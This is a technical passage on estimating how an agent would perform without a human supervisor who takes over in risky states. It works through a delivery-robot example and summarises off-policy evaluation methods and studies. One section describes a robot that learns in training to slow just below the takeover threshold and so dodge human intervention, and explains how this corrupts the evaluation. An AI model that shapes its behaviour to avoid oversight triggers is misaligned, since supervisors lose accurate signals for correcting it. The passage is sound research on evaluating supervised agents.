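Their application is a risk assessment used in Dane County, Wisconsin, to advise a judge on whether to require cash bail. It calculates scores from nine risk factors with a fixed formula. An experiment randomized whether the judge saw the scores and the recommendation, and the judge saw them in 948 of 1,891 cases. The formula was deterministic, so no case could have received a different recommendation. The experiment can therefore provide evidence about the effect of showing the recommendations, but it provides no overlap for evaluating changes to them.

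A looser takeover rule leaves the agent in control in some states that are now in R. Suppose the company considers letting the robot handle the gentler half of its slope deliveries, which make up 5% of the total, and that the human succeeds on 90% of them. The new success rate would be

0.945 − 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.05 × x = 0.900 + 0.05x

where x is the robot's success rate on those deliveries. The log contains no attempts by the robot from which to estimate x.

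A stricter rule has the human take over in more states. Suppose that 500 of the 9,000 ordinary deliveries cross wet cobbles, where the robot succeeds 80% of the time, and that the company considers having the human take over there too. The new success rate would be

0.945 − 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.05 × y = 0.905 + 0.05y

where y is the human's success rate on wet cobbles. The human has never driven on them, so the log doesn't identify y either. People often assume that more human control must be at least as safe, but this depends on y being at least 0.80. A remote operator with a delayed video feed might do worse than that.

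The two gaps are mathematically symmetrical but very different in practice. The company can estimate y by having the human drive on cobbles for a few weeks, which would take up the human's time and perhaps lose some deliveries. But it can only estimate x directly by letting the robot drive on ice, despite the risk.

Sometimes a log from another group helps. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (2022) considers several groups that each have a different fixed cutoff. Suppose supervisors at one depot take over on slopes above 10 degrees and supervisors at another only above 15. The second depot's log shows how the robot performs between 10 and 15 degrees. To apply this to the first depot, the company needs to know how the depots differ on those slopes. It can observe the difference below 10 degrees, where the robot drives at both depots, but between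 10 and 15 degrees it has to make an assumption about the difference. If the first depot has worse ice, the second depot's results will overstate how well the robot would perform there.

### Trimming

Another option is to replace the original question with one that can be answered from the log. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) describes this as a trade-off, because the answer becomes easier to identify as the new question moves further from the original.

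Trimming limits the question to cases with adequate overlap. For the delivery robot, this gives the same 0.95 as normalised weighting, but the company reports that figure as the success rate on deliveries that never reach the slope.

Even with that description, the trimmed score can mislead when an episode has many steps. Suppose one robot enters a takeover state in 10% of episodes and succeeds in 95% of the rest, while a second robot enters one in 40% of episodes and succeeds in 97% of the rest. The second robot has the better trimmed score, although it needs rescuing four times as often. Its score may be better because so many of its difficult episodes ended in a takeover and were excluded.

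Comparing the robots only on deliveries where neither would enter a takeover state doesn't work well as a repair, because the company would have to know at the start of a delivery whether either robot was going to get into trouble. *Longitudinal weighted and trimmed treatment effects with flip interventions* (2025) explains the equivalent problem in medicine, where patients receive a series of treatments. Whether a patient belongs in the comparison depends on what would happen to them later under each of two different series, only one of which they can receive. The paper proposes "flip" interventions, which change how patients receive treatment instead of trying to pick out a group of patients to compare.

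Other methods restore overlap by changing the problem. An analyst can drop a variable from the record, which the *Diagnostic* paper describes as trading one bias for another. If the company stops recording ice and just writes "slope", the robot's runs down dry slopes will seem to fill the gap, and the estimate will assume that ice makes no difference. "Feasible" interventions, described in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026), replace an action that lacks support with the nearest one that has it. On the icy slope, this would replace the robot's normal speed with the human's slow one, so the estimate would describe a much more careful robot.

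### Incremental propensity policies

Trimming changes which cases are analyzed, whereas Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, changes the policy being evaluated. The propensity score is the probability that someone receives a treatment. Kennedy asks what would happen if everyone's odds of treatment were multiplied by some number δ, rather than if everyone were treated.

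Here, the "treatment" can be leaving the agent in control. Write q(s) for the probability that the agent is in control in state s, so that q = 1 − g. The new probability is

q′ = δq / (δq + 1 − q)

At the crossing, the human takes over on a random half of the visits, so q = 0.5. With δ = 2, the probability that the agent is in control rises to 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3, which changes the odds from 1:1 to 2:1.

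On the icy slope, the human always takes over, so q = 0 and

q′ = (δ × 0) / (δ × 0 + 1 − 0) = 0/1 = 0

for every finite δ. Doubling or even multiplying by a million does nothing to odds of zero. The human still takes over every time under the new policy, so the robot's success rate on the slope is irrelevant to the new question. The same thing happens at the other extreme, since q = 1 gives q′ = δ/δ = 1.

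The average result in a state under the new policy is

[δq · r_agent + (1 − q) · r_human] / (δq + 1 − q)

where r_agent and r_human are the success rates with the agent and the human in control. At q = 0, this reduces to r_human, which the log contains. At the crossing, the agent succeeds 69% of the time and the human 87%:

| δ | Agent in control at the crossing | Agent in control on the icy slope | Success rate at the crossing |
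|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0% | 0.810 |
| 1 (the log as it is) | 50% | 0% | 0.780 |
| 2 | 67% | 0% | 0.750 |
| 10 | 91% | 0% | 0.706 |
| 100 | 99% | 0% | 0.692 |

As δ grows, the crossing approaches the agent's own success rate of 0.69, but the slope stays the same. Kennedy shows that, in general, the treatment in this limit goes to everyone who had any chance of receiving it and to nobody else. Here, the agent would be in control everywhere except R.

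Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2024), in *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, let δ vary by situation and search for the values that give the best results. A company could use this to give the robot more control at crossings it handles well and less at others. The human stays in control on the slope, however large δ is.

Zhao and colleagues also give a weighted version of the formula. Episodes with the agent in control at the decision get a weight of δ/(δq + 1 − q), and those with the human in control get 1/(δq + 1 − q). The standard weight for estimating what the agent would do if it always had control is 1/q, which requires dividing by zero on the slope. The new weight for a slope episode is 1, so the human's result counts unchanged. The new weights are also much smaller where overlap is poor. If the agent is in control on only one visit in 1,000, the standard weight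 is 1,000, while the new one is about 2 when δ = 2.

### Whether to change the question

The best argument for incremental policies is that they represent changes people might actually make. Kennedy's examples are physicians who treat slightly less intensively and judges who become slightly more lenient. A company may likewise want to reduce takeovers gradually at crossings while still having the human take over on the slope.

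Incremental policies are also practical when there are many decisions. Kennedy calculates that a randomised trial with ten yes-or-no treatment decisions would need almost 12,000 patients to keep the chance of missing any possible treatment sequence below 1%. An incremental analysis produces a single curve relating results to δ, however many decisions there are. In *Incremental causal effects*, Bonvini, McClean and Branson (2021) consider the method especially useful for treatment over time, because overlap is more likely to fail there.

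Its weakness is that it leaves the analyst's original question unanswered. Kennedy acknowledges that incremental effects are usually better for describing how results vary with treatment than for recommending the best treatment. Susmann and colleagues make a similar objection to changing the question in general, and add that when the data contain many variables, it can be hard to say which people remain after trimming.

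A more basic problem is that incremental policies can't change a completely fixed takeover rule. The delivery robot has control with probability 0 on the slope and probability 1 everywhere else. No value of δ changes either probability, so the "new" policy is always the supervised system, with a success rate of 0.945. The analysis therefore adds nothing to the raw success rate. Incremental policies are informative only about states where takeovers involve chance.

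Trimming and incremental policies both change the question, which is reasonable for a company that intends to keep having a human take over on the slope. A company deciding whether to remove the human needs to know how the robot would do there, and both methods are designed to avoid estimating that.

Susmann and colleagues argue that, when outcomes have known limits, an analyst can keep the original question and answer it with a range. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) also defends this approach, called partial identification, as the correct form of answer when support is missing, and warns against treating it as a sign of a weak method.

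## Bounds and extrapolation for the takeover states

Without further assumptions, the company knows only that its robot would succeed on the icy slope between 0% and 100% of the time. Putting those extremes into the equation V(π) = 0.855 + 0.1 · V_π(slope), which comes from splitting each episode at its first takeover, gives

0.855 ≤ V(π) ≤ 0.955

Charles Manski and James Robins independently derived such bounds around 1990, and economists often call them Manski bounds. If the total reward after the first takeover must lie between 0 and 1, the width of the range equals the probability that an episode contains a takeover. Here one delivery in ten has a takeover, so the range is 0.1 wide.

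The bottom of the range equals the plain weighting estimate. Unlike that estimate, the range doesn't depend on how the company scores deliveries. Scoring a success as 0 and a failure as −1 only shifts both ends down by 1.

Every value inside the range is consistent with the log. With only 10,000 deliveries, sampling error widens the range to roughly 0.848 to 0.959. More deliveries would reduce the sampling error, but the range would still be at least 0.1 wide.

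The same reasoning bounds the benefit of the takeovers. The human succeeds on the slope 90% of the time, so the benefit there is 0.90 − V_π(slope), which lies in [−0.1, 0.9]. Removing the supervisor could therefore gain up to 100 successful deliveries in 10,000 or lose up to 900. Because the range includes zero, we can't tell from the log whether taking over on the slope helps at all.

Worst-case bounds are still enough for some decisions. Ignoring sampling error, a company that needs a success rate of 0.85 can remove the supervisor. One that needs 0.90 has to know whether the robot would succeed on at least 45% of slope deliveries, since 0.855 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90.

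The bounds are much less useful when takeovers are common. In the earlier example of 200-step episodes with a 1% chance of takeover at each step, 87% of episodes contain a takeover. If the only reward comes at the end, the bounds on the agent's success rate are 0.87 apart.

### The average effect of taking over

The company might also want to compare the human with the robot across all deliveries, not only those on the slope. This comparison is the average effect of takeover, which is the success rate if the human always had control minus the success rate if the robot always did. Susmann and colleagues derive bounds on average effects like this one.

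Write m_h(s) and m_a(s) for the average success in state s with the human and the agent in control. Choose a cutoff c between 0 and ½, and treat a result as missing wherever the probability of observing it is c or less. The part that the log identifies is

M(c) = E[ m_h(s) · 1{g(s) > c} − m_a(s) · 1{g(s) < 1 − c} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The average effect then lies between

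M(c) − P(g(s) ≥ 1 − c) and M(c) + P(g(s) ≤ c)

The lower limit is reached if the agent would always succeed where its results are missing and the human would always fail where the human's results are missing. The upper limit is reached in the reverse case. The distance between the two limits is P(g ≤ c) + P(g ≥ 1 − c).

Under a fixed takeover rule, g is 0 or 1 in every state, so each state is missing one of the two results and the width is 1 even when c = 0. For the delivery robot, treating each delivery as a single decision gives M(0) = 0.1 × 0.90 − 0.9 × 0.95 = −0.765. The lower limit is −0.765 − 0.1 = −0.865, and the upper limit is −0.765 + 0.9 = 0.135.

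Without a log, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1. A log halves that range, but under a fixed rule the range always includes zero, so the log never shows which of the two is better on average. In the worst case for the human, the human would fail wherever the robot drove and the robot would succeed wherever the human drove, so the human can't come out ahead. In the best case, those outcomes are reversed and the robot can't come out ahead.

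The range for the robot's own value is ten times narrower than the range for the average effect. The robot's value depends only on the robot's results, which are missing for 10% of deliveries. The average effect also depends on the human's results, which are missing for the other 90%.

These bounds are more informative when takeovers involve chance. Suppose 1% of deliveries cross a bridge where the human leaves the robot in control only once in 1,000 visits. Importance sampling gives each of those visits a weight of 1,000. Setting c to 0.001 removes these weights by treating the robot's results on the bridge as missing, which adds 0.01 to the width of the bounds.

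A higher cutoff thus reduces sampling error but leaves more results missing. Susmann and colleagues try many cutoffs, widen all the resulting intervals to account for choosing among them, and report the narrowest. They also replace the sharp cutoff with a gradual one, which makes the bounds easier to estimate and can only widen the range.

Their first simulation compared this method with a doubly robust estimate, in data where some people were almost certain to receive the treatment and others almost certain not to. The true effect was about 0.227. They generated 5,000 datasets at each of several sizes, and selected ones that contained at least one weight above 100. With 100 people per dataset, the bounds detected a nonzero effect 49% of the time, compared with 3% for the doubly robust estimate. With 1,000 people, the average 95% interval was about 0.17 wide for the bounds and 1.35 for the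 doubly robust estimate.

The bounds did less well in unselected datasets. With 100 people, they detected the effect 34% of the time, while the doubly robust estimate detected it 51% of the time. The doubly robust estimate was usually more precise but occasionally useless. Its average interval widened from 0.52 to 0.90 as the datasets grew from 100 people to 1,000, because a larger dataset is more likely to contain an extreme weight.

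Susmann and colleagues also reanalysed records of 5,735 hospital patients, 2,184 of whom received a right heart catheter within 24 hours of admission. The doubly robust 95% interval for the catheter's effect on 30-day survival included every value from −1 to 1. The narrowest interval from the bounds was −0.10 to −0.03, or 3 to 10 percentage points lower survival. This assumes that the 72 recorded variables account for everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and survival.

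The bounds worked well there because very few patients had extreme probabilities of treatment. Under a fixed takeover rule, every state has an extreme probability of takeover, so no cutoff narrows the range for the average effect.

### Smoothness bounds

Assuming that similar states have similar results can narrow the worst-case range. If the robot succeeds 70% of the time on slopes that are almost bad enough for a takeover, it may seem unlikely to fail every time on slightly worse ones.

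*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* turns this idea into bounds. Ordinary importance sampling estimates the part of the value that comes from supported actions, which is 0.855 for the delivery robot. To limit the remaining part, 0.1 · V_π(slope), the paper assumes that the average reward of an action is Lipschitz, which means that for any two states s and s′,

|r(s,a) − r(s′,a)| ≤ L · d(s,s′)

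Here d is the distance between the states, and L, the Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which the average reward can change. If L is infinite, the bounds are the same as the worst-case bounds.

The lower limit comes from a linear program, a problem of minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. Give each logged state i a number t_i, standing for the average reward of the action there. The task is to

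minimise (1/n) Σ π(a|s_i) · t_i, summing over states where the action is unsupported,

subject to two conditions. First, t_i must equal the reward estimated from the log wherever the action is supported. Second, no two numbers may differ by more than L times the distance between their states. Maximising the same sum gives the upper limit.

This would be slow to solve directly, because every pair of states adds a constraint. The worst-case computing time for a general solver grows like n⁵. Fortunately, there is an exact shortcut:

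lowest possible t_i = the largest value of r̂(s_j) − L · d(s_i,s_j) over all supported states s_j

where r̂ is the estimated reward. When outcomes must lie between 0 and 1, any limit below 0 becomes 0, and any above 1 becomes 1. The shortcut works because unsupported states never tighten the limits on one another. A limit that reaches state C from state A by way of state B has to cover at least as much distance as one that comes directly from A, so it is never stricter. The computing time now grows like n². For 10,000 deliveries, n⁵ is 10²⁰ and n² is 10⁸.

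To apply this to the robot, suppose that the company scores the difficulty of each descent from 0 to 1, based on how steep and slippery it is. The human takes over whenever the score is above 0.6, and the icy slope scores 0.8. The ordinary deliveries include some damp slopes that score 0.6, where the robot drives straight down and succeeds 70% of the time. The icy slope is 0.2 away from these, so the robot's success rate there must lie within 0.2 × L of 0.7:

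| Lipschitz constant L | Success rate on the icy slope | Robot's value | Includes the true value of 0.885? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.905 to 0.945 | No |
| 1.5 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.895 to 0.955 | No |
| 2 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.885 to 0.955 | Only just |
| 3.5 or more | 0 to 1 | 0.855 to 0.955 | Yes |

With L = 1, the range is less than half as wide as the worst-case range, but it excludes the robot's true success rate of 0.3. With L = 2, the true rate is at the very bottom of the range. With L = 3.5, data from the damp slopes do not narrow the range for the icy slope at all.

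The log can only rule out values of L that are too low. Suppose the robot succeeds 80% of the time at a score of 0.5 and 70% at 0.6, and that its success rate never changes faster than this elsewhere in the log. L must then be at least 0.1/0.1 = 1. A company that set L to this minimum would get the range that misses the truth. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* warns that results may be much less smooth where there is no overlap.

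The paper recommends against choosing one value of L in advance. An analyst can instead work out how smooth the results must be to justify a decision. If the company needs a success rate of 0.90, the robot must succeed on 45% of slope deliveries, and the bounds guarantee this only if L is at most (0.70 − 0.45)/0.2 = 1.25. The company can debate whether that limit is plausible for ice.

### The two experiments

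The first experiment used 1,299 records from a dataset about yeast, each belonging to one of four classes. The action was to pick a class, and the reward was 1 for the right one. The logging policy was a copy of the target policy with every probability below 0.05 set to zero. Each test drew a sample from the records and checked whether the bounds, widened by 0.01 at each end, contained the target policy's true value:

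| Lipschitz constant L | Samples of 1,000 | Samples of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 59.7% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 64.6% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 70.6% | 98.4% |
| No smoothness assumption | 75.0% | 99.2% |

The low values of L failed in large samples because the reward model fitted to the supported data violated the limit that L sets, which left the linear program with no solution. An analyst can use this failure as a sign that L is too low. With 1,000 records, even the worst-case bounds failed to contain the true value a quarter of the time, because these intervals don't account for sampling error. According to the paper, constructing proper confidence intervals for the smoothness bounds is still an open problem.

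The remaining smoothness assumption was also weak. Each feature ranges from 0 to 1, but with L = 5, if two records differ by 0.2 on a single feature, the result of one doesn't limit the possible results of the other.

The second experiment used clicks on news articles on Yahoo's front page in May 2009. Yahoo had picked the articles at random, so the researchers could calculate the right answer and then discard data to create a gap. They took an hour of data with 16,628 visits and kept the 10,086 that fit a cautious logging policy. This policy showed only articles expected to do well to users who scored 0.5 or less on one feature, and any article to everyone else. The target policies restricted fewer users, with cutoffs from 0.25 to 0.4.

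| Cutoff in the target policy | Visits without overlap | Reduction in width from assuming L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

A regression model that extrapolated into the gap overestimated the target policies' values. Lower cutoffs widened the gap and put more visits in it, which increased both the model's error and the width of the smoothness bounds.

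These results show that assuming smoothness can remove most of the width of the worst-case bounds when the gap is narrow and outcomes change gradually. Neither experiment tests a boundary drawn where someone expects outcomes to collapse.

### Whether smoothness is credible for takeovers

Supervisors often take over in states where a small change in the situation makes a large difference. For example, a robot's tyres grip a slope until it becomes slightly too slippery, and then the robot slides. If the supervisor has judged this well, success falls steeply just inside R, and the fastest change outside R is a poor guide to how steep that fall is.

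Smoothness is more believable when the takeover rule has another purpose. If a company requires a human to drive past every school, the robot's results there may be similar to its results on other streets. Smoothness may also be believable close to the boundary if the supervisor takes over long before the robot gets into difficulty, but the robot's results would still drop somewhere further inside R.

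The answer also depends on how the company measures distance. Two slopes with surface temperatures of 1°C and −1°C differ by only 2°C, but one is wet and the other may be frozen. A score that places them far apart would allow a lower L, but the company would need to know where the robot starts to slide to construct it. Including more variables tends to put states farther apart, which makes the bounds looser.

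The monotonicity assumption, which *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* also considers, fits the supervisor's reasoning better. Here it means that the robot does no better on harder descents than on easier ones. The robot succeeds 70% of the time at a score of 0.6, so it would succeed at most 70% of the time at 0.8. Its value would then lie between 0.855 and 0.925.

This range is only a little narrower than the worst-case range, but it excludes the supervised system's 0.945. The benefit of takeover on the slope is at least 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, so the company can conclude that the human helps there without choosing a value for L. Adding the smoothness assumption with L = 2 would narrow the success rate on the slope to between 0.3 and 0.7. (The shortcut doesn't work in general when an analyst combines the two assumptions.)

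Monotonicity can also fail. In the town where a snowbank catches sliding robots, the robot succeeds on the icy slope 80% of the time, more often than on the damp ones. A difficulty score based on steepness and ice would wrongly rank the icy slope as harder, and the log would contain no evidence of the error.

### Comparing results at the takeover threshold

The methods so far use the robot's results outside R to bound its results inside R. The human's results just inside R can help too. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* describes a form of regression discontinuity design that works even when the rule depends on many variables and the boundary has a complicated shape.

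It relies on the limit of the approximate propensity score, which is the average probability of an action over a small neighbourhood of a state, as that neighbourhood shrinks to nothing. For a difficulty score of 0.58, a neighbourhood extending 0.05 either side runs from 0.53 to 0.63, and the human takes over in the 30% of it above 0.6. This share falls to zero as the neighbourhood shrinks. At exactly 0.6, the share is one half for a neighbourhood of any size. On the icy slope, at 0.8, it is 100% for any neighbourhood that doesn't reach back to 0.6.

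The analyst picks a small neighbourhood around each case, applies the rule to random points within it and keeps the cases where both actions occur. A regression on these cases estimates the difference in results between the two actions, adjusting for how often each action occurs in the neighbourhood.

If average results change continuously with the score, we can identify the average results of both actions at the threshold from the log. Suppose a few takeovers also happen at scores just above 0.6, too few to affect the totals, and the human succeeds in 95% of them. The robot succeeds 70% of the time at 0.6, so the benefit of takeover at the threshold is 0.25. This is a good guide to what would happen if the company raised the threshold from 0.60 to 0.61, but we can't infer the robot's results at 0.8 from it.

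To go further, the paper assumes that the difference in average reward between any two actions is the same in every state. As long as the boundaries link all the actions together, the log then identifies the value of every policy. For the robot,

V(π) = 0.945 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.92

which implies a success rate on the slope of 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. The true figures are 0.885 and 0.30, because the human's advantage on the slope is actually 0.60.

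This assumption fits takeovers particularly badly, since a sensible supervisor takes over where doing so helps most. It is also impossible in this example. The robot succeeds in 95% of ordinary deliveries in the log, so a human who was 25 percentage points better everywhere would have to succeed in 120% of them.

The paper suggests dividing the states into groups and assuming a constant difference only within each group. But every group would have to include part of the boundary. Slopes scoring from 0.6 to 0.8 could form one group, but the difference would still have to be constant within it, and that assumption fails here.

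### Simulations and a coupon study

The paper's two simulations each used 50,000 cases, 100 background variables and five actions. In the first, the logging policy chose actions at random in 1% of cases and followed a fixed rule in the rest. Using the boundary as well as the random cases reduced the typical error from 0.118 to between 0.112 and 0.115. In the second, the logging policy followed a fixed rule in every case. The boundary method had a typical error of 0.055 to 0.058, compared with 0.342 for a linear regression model.

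The second result is impressive, but the simulated data were built with constant differences between actions. The regression model also assumed constant differences, and it failed because it had the wrong form for the background variables. The simulations therefore show that the method copes well with complicated background variables, but they don't test what happens when the differences vary.

The paper also applied the method to data from Mercari, an online marketplace. Mercari used a fixed rule to select new customers for a coupon. It predicted the coupon's effect on each customer and chose the top 80%. In a simple comparison, the selected customers spent less than the others, by 17% of average spending. Near the boundary, the estimated effect was positive, between 35% and 92% of average spending depending on the size of the neighbourhood.

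The rule apparently selected people who were unlikely to buy much anyway, which made the coupon look harmful. Similarly, a human who takes over only on the hardest descents can have a lower success rate than the robot and still be the better driver there.

Customers made an estimated $80 to $134 of extra purchases for each extra dollar of coupon points they used. Mercari kept 10% of each purchase, so it needed more than $10 of extra purchases per dollar of points to make a profit. The smallest neighbourhood, which best isolates the boundary, gave an estimate of $80 with a standard error of $130. The larger neighbourhoods gave more precise estimates but included customers further from the boundary. If the coupon's effect varies between customers, these results support offering it to slightly more people, not to everyone.

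### Hidden judgement and agents that adapt

Mercari could run its coupon rule on any imaginary customer. The method requires this because it calculates what the rule would do at every point in a neighbourhood. A company can test its takeover rule this way if software triggers the takeovers, but not if a person takes over when something looks wrong.

Human judgement can also make overlap appear where there is none. Suppose half of the damp slopes scoring 0.6 have patches of black ice, which the human can see but the sensors can't detect. The robot succeeds on 90% of slopes without black ice and 50% of those with it, or 70% overall. If the human takes over whenever there is black ice, the log will contain takeovers on half of the slopes scoring 0.6, and they will look random to an analyst who has only the sensor data. The robot's success rate on the other half is 90%, so an analyst who treats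 the takeovers as random will overestimate its overall success rate by 20 percentage points.

Recording the black ice would remove this bias, but it would also remove the apparent overlap at 0.6.

A robot that learns to avoid takeovers causes a different problem. Suppose the human takes over whenever the robot reaches the top of a descent at more than 10 km/h. At first, 100 of the robot's arrivals are just under 10 km/h and another 100 are just over. In each group, half the roads have good grip and half are slippery, but the log doesn't record which. The robot succeeds 90% of the time on roads with good grip and 50% of the time on slippery ones, so its success rate just below the threshold is 70%.

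Now suppose that training penalises takeovers, and the robot learns to brake to 9.9 km/h. It can do this only on roads with enough grip, so 50 arrivals move from just above the threshold to just below it. The group below now has 100 roads with good grip and 50 slippery ones, and the robot's success rate there rises to 77%. All 50 roads just above are slippery, and the robot would succeed on half of them. The two groups no longer contain similar roads, although neither the takeover rule nor the difficulty of any road has changed.

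A pile-up of arrivals just below the threshold, such as 150 below and 50 above, is a warning sign that a company could check for before trusting a threshold comparison. Keeping the agent unchanged during logging and giving it no information about the threshold would be safer still, though the agent may already have learned to avoid takeovers in earlier training. Deliberately randomising takeovers near the threshold would remove the need to assume that cases just above and just below it are alike.

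### Using earlier states

The robot never controls its own descent of the icy slope. But at the depot, nobody knows yet whether a delivery will end on ice, so judging from there, the robot might or might not keep control. Tamano's method, DOLCE, uses this uncertainty to create overlap by calculating importance weights from an earlier state instead of the current one.

Write z for the earlier state. DOLCE averages both policies over the current states that could follow z, and uses the ratio as the weight:

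w(z,a) = E[π(a|s) | z] / E[b(a|s) | z]

Suppose every delivery starts from the same depot and ends with a descent that is icy 10% of the time. The robot would always drive down at normal speed, but the human takes over on ice and drives slowly. Given only the starting depot, the executed policy drives down at normal speed with probability 0.9, and the agent would do so with probability 1. The weight on normal speed is 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, so there is no division by zero.

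DOLCE combines these weights with a reward model q̂, which predicts the result of each action in each state. Its estimate is the average of

w(z,a) · [outcome − q̂(s,z,a)] + Σ π(a′|s) · q̂(s,z,a′)

where a is the logged action and the sum runs over the actions a′ that the agent might take. If the model predicts a success rate of m_dry for driving at normal speed on dry descents and m_icy on icy ones, the expected estimate for the delivery robot works out as

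0.95 − 0.1 × (m_dry − m_icy)

This equals the true value of 0.885 if the model predicts a gap of 0.65 between dry and icy descents. A model that predicts 0.80 and 0.15 therefore gives the correct answer, even though both predictions are 15 percentage points too low. A model that leaves out ice predicts no gap, so the estimate is 0.95, the same as with normalised weighting.

Tamano calls this property residual invariance, and his proof that the estimate is unbiased requires it. Once the earlier state and the action are fixed, the model's error must not vary with the current state. The proof also requires two conditions beyond the usual ones. The logged action must depend only on the current state, which fails if the human takes over because the robot wobbled a minute ago. There must also be overlap from the earlier state, which fails for any delivery that was already certain at the start to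 end on ice.

Assuming residual invariance is weaker than assuming a perfect model, but it is still a strong assumption about the slope. The log contains no descents on ice at normal speed, so it provides no evidence about the gap between dry and icy descents at that speed. DOLCE includes a training procedure that encourages residual invariance and a score for choosing between several earlier states. Both use the actions in the log, so neither can detect that the model is wrong about driving at normal speed on ice.

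In Tamano's simulations, DOLCE's error stayed near zero as the share of cases without overlap increased, while the errors of importance sampling, a regression model and the doubly robust estimator rose sharply. But the set-up favoured DOLCE. The variable that determined which cases lost overlap was independent of the earlier state, and this independence guaranteed overlap from that state. The default settings also switched off the part of the simulation that breaks residual invariance.

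Tamano also used intensive-care records to evaluate a rule for giving drugs that raise blood pressure. The earlier states were the patient's measurements one, two and four hours before each decision, and the reward was 1 if blood pressure was adequate an hour later. All four methods estimated the rule's value at 0.953 or 0.954, but the true value is unknown. The ordinary importance weights varied little enough that the 16,043 records carried about as much information as 13,676 unweighted ones. Little overlap was missing, so the agreement doesn't show how well DOLCE would work when a human takes over every time.

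## Proposed actions, human annotations and simulator restarts

The methods so far use only the existing log. A company can also gather new information about the icy slope without letting its robot drive down it. The company can record what the robot would have done, ask people what would have happened next, or recreate the slope in a simulator and let the robot try it there.

### Shadow logs

A shadow log records the actions the agent proposes while the human is in control. It supplies the missing numerator of the importance weight but doesn't contain outcomes.

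The first proposal in a takeover is the most informative. Suppose the robot arrives at the top of the slope at 12 km/h and the human takes over. The robot got there by itself, so its first proposal shows what it would have done next without the human. Three seconds later, the robot is creeping along the kerb because the human steered it there. Its proposal now shows what it would do from a position it would never have reached alone. Joining the proposals from one takeover therefore doesn't give the route the robot would have taken.

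The later proposals are still useful for reweighting through a takeover, which requires knowing π at every step.

A shadow log is more useful if it stores the agent's probabilities rather than only the action it picked. At the obstacle, the probabilities give a human swerve a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6. With only the agent's pick, a human swerve gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 when the agent also picked swerving, and 0 when it picked braking. The average is still 0.6 × 10 = 6, but the weights vary more. Over both actions, the average squared weight rises from 3.8 to 6.4. Using only the picks also assumes that the human's choice doesn't depend on the agent's pick, which is false in systems where the human vetoes individual proposals. With continuous actions such as steering angles, two picks almost never match exactly, so the analyst needs the probabilities.

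A shadow log can narrow the worst-case bounds if the human and the agent would sometimes do the same thing. Suppose a different robot proposes creeping along the kerb in 400 of the 1,000 slope takeovers and driving straight down in the other 600. The human, who always creeps along the kerb, succeeds in 90% of both groups. The company can use the human's results for the first group, so the robot's value is

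0.855 + 0.1 × (0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × x) = 0.891 + 0.06x

where x is the success rate of driving straight down. The range is now 0.891 to 0.951, which is 0.06 wide instead of 0.1. For the original robot, which always proposes driving straight down, the range stays the same.

An agent's proposal can differ from the human's action and still succeed, so how often the two match doesn't measure how often the agent would succeed. In the town with the snowbank, the robot never proposes the human's action on an icy slope, yet it would still get down 80% of the time.

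### Keeping proposals and actions apart

Shadow logs are useful only if an analyst can later tell who did what. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, recommend keeping the proposed and executed actions separately identifiable during a takeover. In their example, a robot tries to pick up a mug and misses, an operator takes over and corrects the motion, and the robot then finishes the job. The log should preserve all three segments and what triggered the takeover. They still count the episode as assisted, even though the robot was in control at the end.

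A second survey with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026), also recommends storing the commands left after safety filtering, the human's changes and what the robot physically did. If a project saves only the smooth motion after the takeover, a model may attribute the human's behaviour to the policy.

The agent policy to evaluate includes any filter that the company would keep after removing the supervisor. Suppose the robot proposes 15 km/h and a speed limiter cuts this to 10 km/h. If the company would keep the limiter, the policy's action is 10 km/h. If the log stores only the robot's raw proposal, the analyst has to reconstruct the limiter's effect.

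Mixing up who was in control also distorts training. Many robots learn with a critic, a model that predicts how much reward will follow from an action. Suppose the robot speeds towards the slope, the human rescues it and the parcel arrives. A critic trained on that success with no record of the rescue will predict a high reward for speeding towards slopes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes TORL-VLA, a system whose critic doesn't credit the policy's earlier actions with success achieved after a takeover. Splitting the agent's value at the first takeover uses the same boundary.

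### Asking people what would have happened

A person who knows the slope may be able to judge how a fast descent would end. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) proposes collecting such judgements and combining them with logged data. Its main example is medicine, where a clinician could say what would probably have happened to a patient under a different treatment.

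The obvious approach is to add each judgement to the log as an extra episode. This gives a biased estimate, even when every judgement is right, because it changes how often each state appears. Suppose supervisors correctly judge that driving straight down succeeds 30% of the time, and the company adds one judgement for each of the 1,000 slope deliveries. The log now has 11,000 episodes, 2,000 of them on the slope. Half of those drive straight down, so each gets a weight of 2. The estimate is

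(8,550 + 1,000 × 2 × 0.30) / 11,000 ≈ 0.832

compared with a true value of 0.885. The slope now makes up 18% of the episodes instead of 10%.

Tang and Wiens avoid this by dividing each logged decision between the real outcome and the judgements about it. Write λ(a) for the share given to action a, with the shares adding up to 1 for each decision. An action that wasn't taken can have a positive share only if somebody annotated it. The next step is to calculate how much information about each action the combined data contain:

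b⁺(a|s) = Σ_{a′} λ̄(a|s,a′) · b(a′|s)

where λ̄(a|s,a′) is the average share given to a when the logged action was a′. This b⁺ replaces b in the importance weights. If the logged action was a and its outcome was r, the decision contributes

λ(a) · [π(a|s)/b⁺(a|s)] · r + Σ_{a′≠a} λ(a′) · [π(a′|s)/b⁺(a′|s)] · j(a′)

where j(a′) is the annotator's judgement of the average outcome of a′.

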